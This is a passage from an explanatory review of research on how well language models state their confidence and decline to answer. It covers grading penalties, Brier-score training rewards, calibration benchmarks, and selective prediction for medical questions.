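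Changing the grading does not guarantee that models will change their answers. In AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 was told to decline when unsure, but it still gave wrong answers to most of the questions it could not answer correctly. Either its training outweighed the instruction or it could not tell which answers were wrong, and the incentive argument explains only the first. A model may also decline often without responding to the penalty, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws for open models given a scoring rule. A direct test would raise the stated penalty and check whether a model declines more questions, starting with those it is most likely to get wrong.

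Penalties also matter less for questions that have no answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates the questions in AbstentionBench, many of which lack information or rest on false premises, from questions that have an answer the model may not reliably produce. A grader can mark declining as correct for the first kind, but whether a model should decline the second kind depends on how reliably that model can answer.

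Damani, Puri and colleagues change the training reward instead. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward combines correctness with the Brier score. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r − (q − r)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a probability of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. Damani and colleagues report that this improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often made calibration worse in other domains. This method leaves the decision to decline to the user, who can set a different threshold for each purpose.

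### How good is the confidence that models state?

Such thresholds only work if the stated numbers are reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger size and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

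Several models did worse than random guesses given with suitably low confidence. This can happen even when a model is usually right, because one that is right 70% of the time but always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.30. Guessing among four options and claiming 25% confidence scores 0.19, which is better, although the answers are useless. Two models beat the human tester, but one person is too few for a reliable comparison with humans.

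*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence and its accuracy on questions answered from evidence. In the clean condition, the model stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. With the evidence buried, it still stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of 123 answers, and 81.4% of those were right. About 26 of the 123 answers in the buried condition were wrong, and a reviewer who checked only the answers below 90% confidence would have found four of them. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

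The Fable line's stated confidence is therefore fairly accurate here, although the line guesses often on AA-Omniscience. The versions and tasks differ, but the two results would be compatible even if they didn't, because a model can give an answer despite assigning it low confidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra has also predicted its own success on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it pick 100 open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. The probabilities ranked the conjectures it settled above the others with an AUROC of 0.714, well above chance. The test was demanding because the model had already left out the conjectures it rated below 50%.

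Some of this skill may be a general sense of which questions are hard. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked 20 models for yes-or-no judgements of confidence on six benchmarks and found no sign that the models were judging their own particular abilities. If two models with different gaps in their knowledge doubt the same questions, their confidence reflects the difficulty of the questions more than what each model knows. A calibration test on a single model cannot distinguish a sense of difficulty from self-knowledge.

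### Medicine and law

Rankings from general questions do not carry over reliably to specialist fields. In the 2025 results of AA-Omniscience, models from three laboratories led in its six domains, which include health and law, and Jackson and colleagues advise choosing models by domain. Most of the evidence on uncertainty concerns medicine. The law questions in AA-Omniscience measure whether a model answers or declines, but do not ask for its confidence. The study of metacognition includes LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, but only with yes-or-no judgements. ConfidenceBench warns that its results may not hold in other domains or for long answers.

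In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested entropy-based methods on trivia and on two sets of biomedical and medical questions, with four families of models. They set a low target error rate and checked whether a system could meet it by withholding uncertain answers. For some models, entropy led to unreliable decisions about when to withhold. Adding a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right, generally improved both calibration and the trade-off between errors and coverage. The probe needs labelled examples, so a hospital would first have to mark a sample of the model's answers to the hospital's own questions.
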